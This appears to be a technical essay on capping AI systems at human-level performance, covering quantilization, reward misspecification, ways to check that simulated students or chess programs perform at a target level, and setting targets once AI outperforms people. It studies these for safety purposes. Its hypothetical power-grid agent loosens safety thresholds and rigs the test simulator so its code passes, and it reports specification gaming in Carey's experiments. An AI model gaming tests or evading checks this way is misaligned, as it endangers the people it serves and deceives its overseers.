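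The guarantee in the last column is best when q is about 31%. As q falls below that, the possible harm grows faster than the score. *When to use quantilization* makes the general point that quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. *Embedded Agency* calls q a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A developer who can see only the average score gets no warning of this and has reason to keep lowering q.

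### Where the bound fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines which kinds of reward error a quantilizer can handle. A quantilizer gives the best guarantee when the reward can overstate quality by any amount but can't understate it by more than a fixed amount. If the limits are reversed, either imitation or maximization gives a better guarantee. If neither error is limited, only imitation has a guarantee, because human work may contain rare benefits that the reward misses, such as spotting a fraud, which offset its hidden harms. A quantilizer might lose these benefits while keeping the harms.

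Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the reward measured only how far it leaned. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. Quantilizers outperformed maximizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, using the top 1% of demonstrations, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous. The results also didn't follow the theory, since the guarantee applied only to pinball.

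The bound is only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. For a human-level target, the obvious source is the reference group. But a thousand recorded cases probably won't include a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases, so the developer may not know how much harm the base distribution causes, or how much ten times that harm would be.

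MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid handing its work to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution. That assumption was easier to make in 2015. If paralegals now regularly pass their work to AI systems, delegation is an ordinary action, and a quantilizer based on their behaviour may well delegate too.

A quantilizer that makes three decisions in a row with q at 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as it is in the base distribution. A sequence that people follow once in 10,000 cases could then happen once in ten. The original bound on harm still holds if each action does its harm independently of the others, but not if the harm comes from the combination. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions over many steps. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the computing needed doesn't grow exponentially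 with the size of the problem.

### Is the lost performance worth it?

Limiting how hard a system optimizes usually lowers its performance, and for skilled work the loss can be large. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts, so limiting it to their level would take about 2.3 times as much computing time for the same result. But a card-playing program for beginners can play at club level without losing anything its users want.

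In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a mathematical case for limits. In their model, a designer gives an agent an outcome-based reward that captures the designer's real preferences only imperfectly. The agent knows how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent does catastrophically badly unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences.

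One example is an AI system that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a blackout. An incompetent agent would be much less dangerous because it would struggle to get its code accepted.

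The proof gives a minimum for how much information a safe reward must contain:

information ≥ b/p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be, and b grows as good outcomes become rarer. If b is 4 bits and p is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits. A human choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. But for the grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them in case some turn out to be unattainable.

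So how much the theorem should worry a developer depends on numbers that nobody has measured for a real task. The basic version also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but people's preferences usually follow patterns. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to achieve.

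They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of reward and limit on the agent beats the "contemporary value", roughly how well things go before anyone deploys the AI system. For the power grid, this is its value under its current human managers. The proof doesn't show how to find the right limit or how large the improvement would be. The result supports limiting the agent, but gives no particular reason to set the limit at the level of skilled people.

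The limit in this proof is a penalty on KL divergence from harmless default behaviour, much like the drift penalty in language-model training. This penalty controls rare harms less reliably than a quantilizer does. Suppose people take a harmful action once in a million cases, and an agent takes it once in ten but otherwise behaves as they do. The agent's KL divergence from people is only about 1.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a larger divergence, 2.3, but would take the harmful action at most once in 100,000 cases.

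Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can locate the breaking point in advance. They recommend stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't optimize beyond a certain point. Marklund and colleagues accept that such limits also reduce how much value a system can produce, and hope that systems can instead keep learning what people want while working. The closest evidence so far comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, who repeatedly retrained the reward model and reduced over-optimization without eliminating it.

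## Checking that a model performs at the human level

A model that gets 69% on a reading test may still be a poor imitation of children who average 69%. It might give every simulated child the same score, fail questions that children find easy, or make mistakes that no child would make. The table lists five checks in order, and a model can pass one and still fail the next.

| Check | Measure | What can still be wrong |
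|---|---|---|
| Average | Gap between the model's average score and people's | Every simulated person scores the same |
| Spread | Divergence between the two distributions of scores | The model fails the wrong tasks |
| Tasks missed | Correlation between success rates on each task, or fit to people's item characteristic curves | The wrong answers are unlike people's |
| Kinds of error | Share of people choosing each wrong option, or the rate of each kind of mistake | The match holds only for tasks used in development |
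| New tasks | The same measures on tasks kept out of development | The model performs differently under other conditions |

The best evidence on these checks comes from simulated students, because a simulated student is supposed to perform at a stated level and no higher.

### The average and the spread

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* uses 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to 750 reading questions. It compares two halves of the classes to show how close a perfect imitation could be expected to get. One half averaged 68.7% and the other 66.1%. Six language models, told to answer like a typical fifth-grader, averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%.

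A developer should check that the whole confidence interval for the model's average lies inside the acceptable band, because a short test may not show a significant difference even when there is a real one.

To compare the spread of scores, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

This measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. It was 0.006 between the two halves of the pupils and 0.634 to 0.773 between the models and the pupils. Random guessing was closer to the pupils than the models were, at 0.518, although guessers averaged only 37.8%. Guessers' scores vary more than the models' scores, which were bunched near the top.

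The study's remedy limits how much of the text a model can use. In one version, the model writes down at most four facts from the text. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts. This brought the models' averages to within 3 to 13 points of the pupils' averages and cut the divergence to between 0.086 and 0.188.

However, a much cruder method did nearly as well on both checks. The researchers took a model's answers and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average matched. On the two models they tried, the divergence was 0.102 and 0.093, compared with 0.093 and 0.086 for the memory limit. The crude method doesn't simulate any differences in ability between pupils. But each pupil answered only about 30 questions, so chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of roughly

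√(0.687 × 0.313 / 30) = 0.085

or 8.5 points. On a short test, a developer should subtract this chance variation before comparing spreads. If real scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance is 225, of which about 72 is chance and 153 reflects differences between pupils.

### Which tasks the model misses

The simplest check on individual tasks is to correlate the share of people who succeed at each task with the model's success rate on it. The correlation between the two halves of Norwegian pupils was 0.895. It was between 0.24 and 0.33 for the models told to play a fifth-grader, and 0.22 and 0.27 for the randomly changed answers.

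Random guessing reached a correlation of 0.41, higher than any prompted model, probably because of the question formats. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but seldom ticks exactly the right boxes on questions with several correct options, which pupils also found hardest. A correlation of 0.4 on this test is therefore no evidence that the same texts are difficult for a model and for children. Calculating the correlation separately for each format would remove most of this effect.

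The remedy achieved little by this standard. With the four-fact limit, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.38, all lower than random guessing produced. A second version let the model read the question before picking two relevant facts. Its correlations were higher, at 0.29 to 0.46, but its averages still differed from the pupils' by 23 to 28 points. Neither version matched both the pupils' average and their pattern of errors.

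Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested whether models can estimate how hard students find questions. They used questions from four sources, including the American medical licensing exam and the SAT, a college admissions test. Each question had a difficulty rating based on real students. They gave 21 models the questions with the correct answers and asked them to rate each question's difficulty, first without a role and then while playing a weak, average or strong student.

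When the models were given no role, their ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulties, and the best model reached 0.44. Having a model play a single type of student had mixed effects on the correlation. Averaging a model's ratings over all the roles raised the mean correlation to 0.35, but Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise rather than to successful role-play.

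The models also answered the questions themselves in each role. Playing a weak student typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and sometimes raised it. GPT-4.1 scored 88.8% on the SAT reading and writing questions without a role and 91.5% as a weak student. For 70% of the hardest third of the medical questions, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. A model this accurate makes too few errors to show a human pattern, so a developer has to lower its score and also choose which questions it gets wrong.

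### Item characteristic curves

A correlation shows whether a model finds the same tasks hard as people do, but not whether its success rate on each task is right for the level it is supposed to have. For that, examiners use an item characteristic curve, which gives the chance of success on one task for people at each level of ability. The usual formula adds a slope, a, to the Rasch model's ability θ and difficulty b:

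P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The slope a, which examiners call discrimination, shows how sharply the task separates weaker people from stronger ones. When a is close to zero, the curve is nearly flat, so weak and strong people do about equally well.

The five tasks from the Bookmark example have difficulties from −2 to 2 and a slope of 1. People with an ability of 0.71 average 62% on them. The table compares these people with a model that succeeds 62% of the time on every task.

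| Difficulty of the task | People at the target level | Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 94% | 62% | −32 |
| −1 | 85% | 62% | −23 |
| 0 | 67% | 62% | −5 |
| 1 | 43% | 62% | +19 |
| 2 | 22% | 62% | +40 |
| **Average** | **62%** | **62%** | **0** |

The averages are identical, but the typical gap on a single task is 24 points. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the developer divides it by its standard error, √(P(1 − P)/n), where n is the number of attempts. With 50 attempts at each task, the gap on the easiest task is more than nine standard errors. No human ability level fits the model's results, because people at any level do better on easier tasks. Randomly changing a near-perfect model's answers produces this flat pattern.

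Developers can also use the curves to test a simulator that has an adjustable level. As the developer raises the level, the success rate on each task should follow that task's curve. For the role-playing models that Li and colleagues tested, the plotted success rates would be almost flat, since the models' accuracy hardly depended on the role.

Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models to follow the curves directly. Ormerod used 754,000 answers by American sixth-graders to 275 multiple-choice English questions, sorted the pupils into 20 levels labelled from "Critical" to "Exemplary", and trained the models to choose each answer option with the same probability as pupils at the stated level.

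On questions left out of training, the difficulties from the best model's curves had a correlation of 0.50 with the real ones, and the slopes had a correlation of 0.45. The curves therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in difficulty and a fifth of the variation in slope. On medical exam questions, the best correlation for difficulty was 0.38, and the typical error was only 7% smaller than it would be if every question were predicted to have the same difficulty. Ormerod considers the method useful for low-stakes pre-testing but not reliable enough for high-stakes use. A developer checking a performance target therefore still needs curves from real people, which takes a lot of data. Each of the English questions had between 600 and 8,000 answers.

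### The kinds of error

A model may fail the same tasks as people at the target level but make different mistakes. Many children who can't add fractions work out ½ + ⅓ by adding the tops and the bottoms, which gives ⅖. On a multiple-choice question, a model that imitates a weak pupil realistically should choose ⅖ much more often than the other wrong options. Examiners can fit a curve for each option, showing how often pupils at each level of ability choose it. The curve for a common misconception is high among weaker pupils and falls as ability rises. A model that fails the right questions but picks its wrong answers at random would match the curve for the correct option but not the others.

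Writing has no answer options, so researchers count different kinds of mistake instead. Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026), in *SWIM*, had models write essays like those of American pupils in grades 7 to 10. Each model received a list of target scores for qualities such as content, organization and grammar, and an automatic scorer then graded the result. The researchers prompted some models and trained others on real essays. They then trained the latter further with the reward

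reward = 1 − average of (|score − target| / range of the scale)

This reward penalizes an essay that scores above the target as much as one that scores equally far below it, so it trains the model to match the target. For the larger of the two trained models, agreement between target and actual scores rose from 0.47 after training on essays to 0.62 with the reward, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best result from prompting was 0.58, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

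But matching the scores didn't make the essays realistic. The table compares essays by real low-scoring pupils with essays that models wrote to similar targets.

| Feature | Real pupils | Prompted Claude | Trained on essays | Trained further with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
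| Capitalization errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 3.45 |

Claude imitated weak writing mainly through surface errors. It made about 19 times as many capitalization errors as real pupils and wrote much simpler sentences. The trained models came closer to the pupils' sentence structure but made hardly any mistakes. Training with the reward brought the scores closer to the targets but moved the spelling and grammar error rates further from the pupils', so the scorer must have given low marks for other reasons. A teacher who practised marking on these essays would see very few of the errors that weak writers make.

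Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, tried to get realistic errors without any student data. They asked GPT-4o to write wrong answers of two kinds. Conceptual errors come from misunderstanding an idea, while procedural errors come from carrying out the steps incorrectly. They trained a small model on these answers, then blended it with a stronger one. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit, and the method mixes the two models' logits:

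blended logit = (1 − p) × weak model's logit + p × strong model's logit

When there are only two possible answers, blending the models multiplies powers of their odds. If the strong model's odds of choosing the right answer are 9 to 1 and the weak model's are 1 to 3, an even blend has odds of √(9 × ⅓), or about 1.7 to 1, which is a 63% chance. To hit a target score, the developer tries many values of p, measures the accuracy at each and keeps the value that comes closest to the target. This matches the average score, and the weak model is supposed to supply the right kind of errors.

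Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the generated answers and real pupils' answers to science questions. With the stronger of the two models they blended, the distance was about 32 for their method and between 40 and 44 when they only added noise to that model. Training the small model on errors reduced the distance but made a second measure of similarity slightly worse. The evidence that blending works better than adding noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that the invented errors resemble real ones.

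### New tasks

The last check is to repeat the others on tasks not used in development. A developer who tunes a setting until the average is right on one test has shown only that the setting works on that test. Liu and colleagues used their blended models to estimate how hard questions are. Without target scores to calibrate the blend, the correlation between estimated and real difficulty was 0.40 to 0.43 for maths questions (0.44 to 0.45 with target scores), but only 0.19 to 0.28 for science questions from outside the training set. The science questions also needed written answers, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the drop.

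The essays in *SWIM* are a weaker test of novelty because the same eight topics appeared in training and testing. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the models would write about a new topic. The trained models did not copy, however, since none of their essays on topics without a source text nearly duplicated a training essay.

When the reward comes from a scorer, the developer also needs a new scorer for the check. Do and colleagues regraded their essays with a differently built model that was not used in training. The reward still improved agreement with the targets by 0.12, compared with 0.14 under the original scorer, so most of the gain was not specific to that scorer. However, both scorers were trained on the same human grades and could fail to detect the same problems, such as the missing grammar errors.

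### Chess programs that play at a chosen rating

Chess has two advantages over classroom tests: a good scale and plenty of opponents. Players' Elo ratings come from the results of their games, and a difference of d points predicts the stronger player's share of the points:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program that plays exactly at its opponents' level should therefore score 50% against them.

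*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of models that predict human chess moves. Each model learned from the games of players in one rating band, from around 1100 up to 1900, and was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated near that band. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the set with a single model that takes the players' ratings as an input.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a similar program called Allie from 91 million human games. It also predicts how long a person would think about each move. One version searches further through possible continuations when it predicts that a person would think longer. The researchers tested the original Maia and several versions of Allie in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people.

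| Program | Average gap from opponents' rating | Largest gap | Level against 1100-rated players | Level against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

A 49-point gap means scoring about 57% instead of 50%, and a 336-point gap means scoring about 87%. Search fixed Allie's weakness against strong players but made it slightly too strong against weak ones. Its accuracy in predicting human moves rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, so that measure alone would barely have shown the 392-point improvement against the best opponents.

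A model can also have the right rating but make unnatural mistakes. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that the weaker settings of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, deliberately choose inferior moves at random. This is much like randomly changing a model's correct test answers. Stockfish's lowest setting has a rating of roughly 1320, but it can still calculate many moves ahead. One of Allie's opponents praised its human mistakes and called Stockfish's "absurd", although all the players knew they were facing a program.

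### What the model could do under other conditions

Performance is what a model does in a given test, while capability is what it could do under other conditions. All five checks measure performance. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), researchers switch Maia-2 between 11 rating bands while keeping its weights and the chess position the same. A test at the lowest setting would not show how well the same weights play at the highest.

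The rating a user enters isn't a reliable guide to the model's capability either. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the newest Maia, whose rating setting runs from 0 to 5000, although the best human players are rated around 3000. When Zhang and colleagues set Allie to 2500 and had it always play its most likely move, it performed at only 2260 against players rated 2500. With search added, the same trained model performed above 2500.

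A prompt can also suppress a skill that the model still has. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, confirmed that Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o could solve school maths problems, then told each model which skills its simulated pupil lacked. Instructions alone or examples alone worked poorly, but the two together produced skill profiles close to the requested ones. This may explain why Li and colleagues saw so little effect from a brief request to play a weak student.

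The results also show that the models still had the skills. The questions had four options, so a pupil without a skill would get about 25% right by guessing. Claude got none of the fourth-grade fraction questions right when simulating a pupil who lacked that skill. Even on 20 questions, a guesser would get every one wrong only about once in 300 tries, so Claude must have used information about the right answers to avoid them. The benchmark rewards this because its ideal score for a missing skill is zero. A better target would be the score expected from guessing, or the rate at which real pupils without the skill succeed.

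To estimate capability, a developer should test the same model with the limit removed by asking for its best work, restoring any text or tools the simulation withheld, allowing more search, and trying further training. If the score rises well above the target, the model performs at the human level only while the limit is in place. That is good enough for a simulated pupil in a teacher-training course, but if the purpose is to keep a system's work within what people can check, the developer also needs to know who can lift the limit. Anyone who can edit the prompt can undo a role, while changing a blend of two models requires access to the program that runs them. Even if the score stays low in all these tests, the model might score higher under conditions the developer did not try.

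## Setting targets when systems outperform the reference group

If a developer removes a system's limits, it may outperform everyone whose scores set the target. The developer can then no longer use those scores to measure how strong the system is, and these people may not be able to judge its best work. They may also be using the same kind of system in their own jobs.

### Scores at the ceiling

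A ceiling effect is the loss of information when scores crowd at the top of a scale. The five tasks from the Bookmark example, with difficulties from −2 to 2, show how quickly it sets in. The table assumes a test of 100 such tasks, 20 at each difficulty, and uses the usual estimate of the error in measured ability:

standard error ≈ 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over all tasks)

| Test-taker | Ability | Expected score | Standard error of the ability |
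|---|---|---|---|
| People at the target level | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 |
| System A | 3 | 91% | 0.37 |
| System B | 5 | 98% | 0.83 |
| System C | 7 | 99.8% | 2.2 |

Systems B and C are as far apart in ability as A and B, but their scores differ by about 1 point instead of 8. A developer can still train toward 62%, because the test measures that level well. The test's ceiling becomes a problem when the reference group scores 98%, since a system with the same score could be far more capable than the group. The ceiling also hides how much performance a developer gives up by limiting a system.

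Several well-known tests have reached this point. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). OpenAI describes these scores as the most the tests can measure.

Measuring the resources a system uses to succeed can leave more room for higher targets. On ARC-AGI-3, the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which the success rate alone wouldn't show. Jaffe and Sherburn compare computing time, and they designed tasks whose best possible score is far beyond what experts achieve. But their main measure depends on how quickly a model reaches the expert's best score and gives no extra credit for exceeding it, so they report final scores separately.

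### Tasks that nobody in the group can do

An Angoff judge can rate a task that no paralegal could do by giving an estimate of zero, but such tasks distort the total score. Suppose a test has 40 ordinary tasks, which the borderline paralegal gets right 70% of the time, and 60 that no paralegal can do. The cut is 28 out of 100, and a system could reach it by solving 28 of those 60 and none of the ordinary ones. The developer should therefore leave tasks that no paralegal can do out of a human-level target.

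Setting a target above the reference group is harder for judges, because they would have to imagine someone more capable than anyone they have met. Critics already doubt that judges can picture a borderline candidate, even though they have met many. The Bookmark method doesn't help, because it relies on ranking tasks by their difficulty for people, and tasks that nobody solves can't be ranked this way.

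Methods based on real work have no human examples above the reference group's best performance. Reward matching takes its target from a demonstration, so the target can't exceed the best demonstration available. The contrasting-groups curve extends past the human data only by extrapolation. If a panel accepts 70% of the highest-scoring human contract reviews, the earlier slope of 0.2 per point puts 90% acceptance about 7 points higher, where there are no human reviews to confirm it. The panel could instead sort AI-written reviews from that range, which works as long as the panel can tell good reviews from bad ones.

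### When the reference group uses AI

People who use AI at work bring its abilities into the baseline. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, worked out how to test a person who has an AI assistant during the exam. Their main concern is the candidate who pastes the task into the assistant and sends back its reply. They call the success rate of the best such shortcut the task's AI floor. If people who can't do the human part of a task always fall back on the shortcut,

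chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F

where c is the AI floor and F is the chance that the person can do the human part. Examiners use the same formula for multiple-choice questions, with c as the chance of a lucky guess.

Suppose an AI assistant working alone passes 70% of tenancy reviews, and paralegals who use it pass 85%. Then F is (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.5, meaning the paralegals succeed on half of the reviews the assistant would fail alone. If an update raises the assistant's own pass rate to 80% and F stays at 0.5, the paralegals' pass rate rises to 90%. A target tied to their pass rate goes up by 5 points although no paralegal has improved.

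A high floor also makes the human part hard to measure. In this example, F is off by 10 points if the paralegals' pass rate is off by 3. Peh and colleagues calculate that tasks with a floor of 50% carry a third of the usual information about people whose ability matches the tasks' difficulty, so a test needs three times as many such tasks.

Examiners can measure the floor before any person takes the test by running the AI alone, which they can't do for the rate of lucky guesses. To show with 95% confidence that the floor is below 10%, they need 29 runs in which the AI never passes. Five such runs show, at the same confidence, only that it is below 45%.

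Peh and colleagues saved about 700 simulated runs of such shortcuts while designing their test. Familiar ways of making a task harder, such as multi-step calculations or conflicting figures, didn't stop the model. At first, ten of their 16 main questions seemed safe from simple copying, even without extra questions about the candidate's own work. Only three of the ten stayed safe against the strongest shortcuts in every condition. They later graded 155 plain copies under stricter rules, and one reached the passing standard. That figure is probably optimistic, because they had revised the questions until the same model failed them. They tested no real candidates, and they work for an institute that is developing the test commercially.

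Banning AI during the test won't necessarily recreate the old reference group. Peh and colleagues borrow a distinction between effects *with* a technology, what people achieve while using it, and effects *of* it, which remain after they stop using it. A paralegal who has used an assistant for five years may have learned from it or lost practice. Research through the 1980s found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching didn't harm pupils' written arithmetic, except in fourth grade, but we can't assume the same of a tool that can do the whole task.

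America's national school assessment dealt with calculators by sorting mathematics questions according to whether a calculator was irrelevant, optional or necessary. A developer could similarly sort tasks by their AI floor and base the target on those with a low floor. But these would be the tasks that AI does badly, so they would no longer represent the job.

### Ahead in some skills and behind in others

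Systems that beat experts on one test can fall well short of ordinary professionals on another. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a building or producing an animation. According to *Remote Labor Index*, by the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark contains 240 projects representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work meets the standard expected of a commissioned professional.

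When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for the leading agent in mid-2026, helped by better agent software. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Human level on this index may be below 100%, since a second professional given the same project might also fall short of the standard.

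Epoch AI also tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme in October. They think benchmarks overstate practical ability, partly because benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade and partly because developers sometimes train models for the tests. Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

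Results on easy questions are more mixed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

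Much of this drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would achieve this only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions.

The result doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Four people answered one question from each group and were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. All four were right on 63% of those questions. Even these figures overstate human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues kept only the groups whose question at least three of the four people solved. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so human consistency is unknown, and a developer can't use this test to set a target for it.

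People and models also did worse on different kinds of questions. People correctly answered 76% of the mathematical and rule-following questions and 84% of the visual ones, while models averaged 98% and 83%. People and models weren't given identical sets of questions, so these figures can only be used to compare which kind each group did worse on. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

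| Work | Human comparison | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games without instructions | Baseline for efficient use of actions | GPT-6 Astra ahead on 96% of levels |
| Designing AI experiments | Best expert attempt | Claude Opus 5.5 about 2.3 times as efficient |
| Easy questions, single try | 90.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8% |
| Freelance projects | Standard of a commissioned professional | Claude Fable 5.2 meets it on 41.3% |
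| Tasks of Epoch AI's staff | Standard for employees | No model meets it on any task |

Adjusting a single setting won't turn this profile into a human one. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its consistent score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. A developer who used that setting to bring the average down to a human level would weaken the system's mathematical and rule-following skills while barely changing its visual skills.

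### Whether strengths may offset weaknesses

When candidates do well on some parts of an exam and poorly on others, examiners use either a compensatory rule, under which strengths offset weaknesses, or a conjunctive rule, which sets a minimum for each part. Averages and most overall indexes are compensatory. Lee notes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, for example, that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

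The usual argument for minimums comes from medicine. Peh and colleagues cite one school's practical exam, in which many students with high overall marks missed actions essential to patient safety. Some licensing exams therefore fail anyone who makes certain critical errors, whatever their other marks. Epoch's results may be a similar case, since an average of 82% did not amount to acceptable work on any one task.

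The compensatory rule has an extra danger when used for a training target. Suppose paralegals average 70 on each of three skills, and an unrestricted system is better than they are at two and worse at the third.

| Skill | Paralegals | System without a limit | One way to meet a target for the average | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 70 | 98 | 98 | 70 |
| Drafting | 70 | 95 | 95 | 70 |
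| Catching deadlines | 70 | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| **Average** | **70** | **78** | **70** | **70** |

The system's average score starts above the target, so training can reach the target by making the system worse at its weakest skill. Exams don't give candidates this incentive, because scoring above the pass mark carries no penalty.

Separate targets prevent this but need more measurement. If a system at the right level has a 90% chance of passing the check on each of six skills, and the errors are independent, it passes all six only 53% of the time. Peh and colleagues saw the same effect when they graded simulated candidates. With one task per area, a candidate could fail the whole test because of a single careless slip. With two shorter tasks per area, the slip averaged out, but a candidate who leaked private information still failed.

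The minimums should also be lower than the level the developer wants overall, because few people are at or above the median in everything. If half the reference group should meet all k minimums, and the skills are unrelated, each minimum belongs at the percentile

100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/k))

For three skills, the minimum for each is about the 21st percentile, and for ten it is the 7th. Real skills tend to be correlated, so the minimums can be somewhat higher.

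A system that matches people on each skill may not match them on whole tasks. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, distinguish tasks that require every skill from tasks where any one of several skills is enough. If a tenancy review needs all three skills in the table, a system that has an independent 70% chance of succeeding at each will complete about 34% of reviews. Paralegals with the same averages may complete more, because those who are good at one skill are often good at the others. The developer should also set a target for complete reviews.

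A mixed rule seems better than either pure rule. The developer can set a minimum for each skill where failure does harm, and an upper limit only where too much skill causes a problem. Serious failures need their own limit. Peh and colleagues count an error as serious only if, among other conditions, a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. A system that leaks clients' data once in a hundred cases fails that standard even if its average scores all match a paralegal's.

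### Keeping the old human level

When a system outperforms people, the easiest response is to keep the target unchanged. A fixed target doesn't rise when someone updates an AI assistant, and a company can't raise it by recruiting a stronger panel. It also keeps results comparable from year to year.

The human target describes people working under conditions that may no longer exist. When the tasks change, the developer needs new human results on the anchor tasks to convert the target, and people who have never worked with AI will become harder to find. A developer who expects to need an unaided baseline should collect it soon and keep the participants' work as well as their scores, so that later graders can rescore it.

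Freezing the level that people reach with a particular AI tool is harder still, because the tool may become unavailable. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions in the summer of 2026. Google retired it and redirected requests to its successor before they ran their final tests.

### Moving to stronger people

A developer can also change the reference group from ordinary professionals to the best expert, a team, or people with better tools. The target still describes human performance, and judges and demonstrations are still available. A team with a month to write a contract review can produce a better example than one lawyer with an hour.

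Setting the target at the best expert's score raises it by a limited amount, even with many experts. If experts' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten averages about 15 points above the mean, the best of 100 about 25, and the best of 1,000 about 32. Each step requires ten times as many experts and adds fewer points than the one before. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the leading model is already ahead of the best expert attempts.

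A reference group with AI tools can set a higher target for systems, but its scores increasingly measure the tools. If the assistant alone passes 95% of tasks, the formula for the AI floor gives a pass rate of 97.5% for paralegals who can do the human part half the time and 95% for those who can never do it. A target based on either group is in practice based on the assistant. This option suits a developer who wants a new system to match the way people now work, but not one who wants a human limit that is independent of AI.

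### Extending the scale past people

A scale that extends above the best expert's level could include a target at, for example, twice that level. It would at least show how far a system exceeds human performance, which a fixed target can't.

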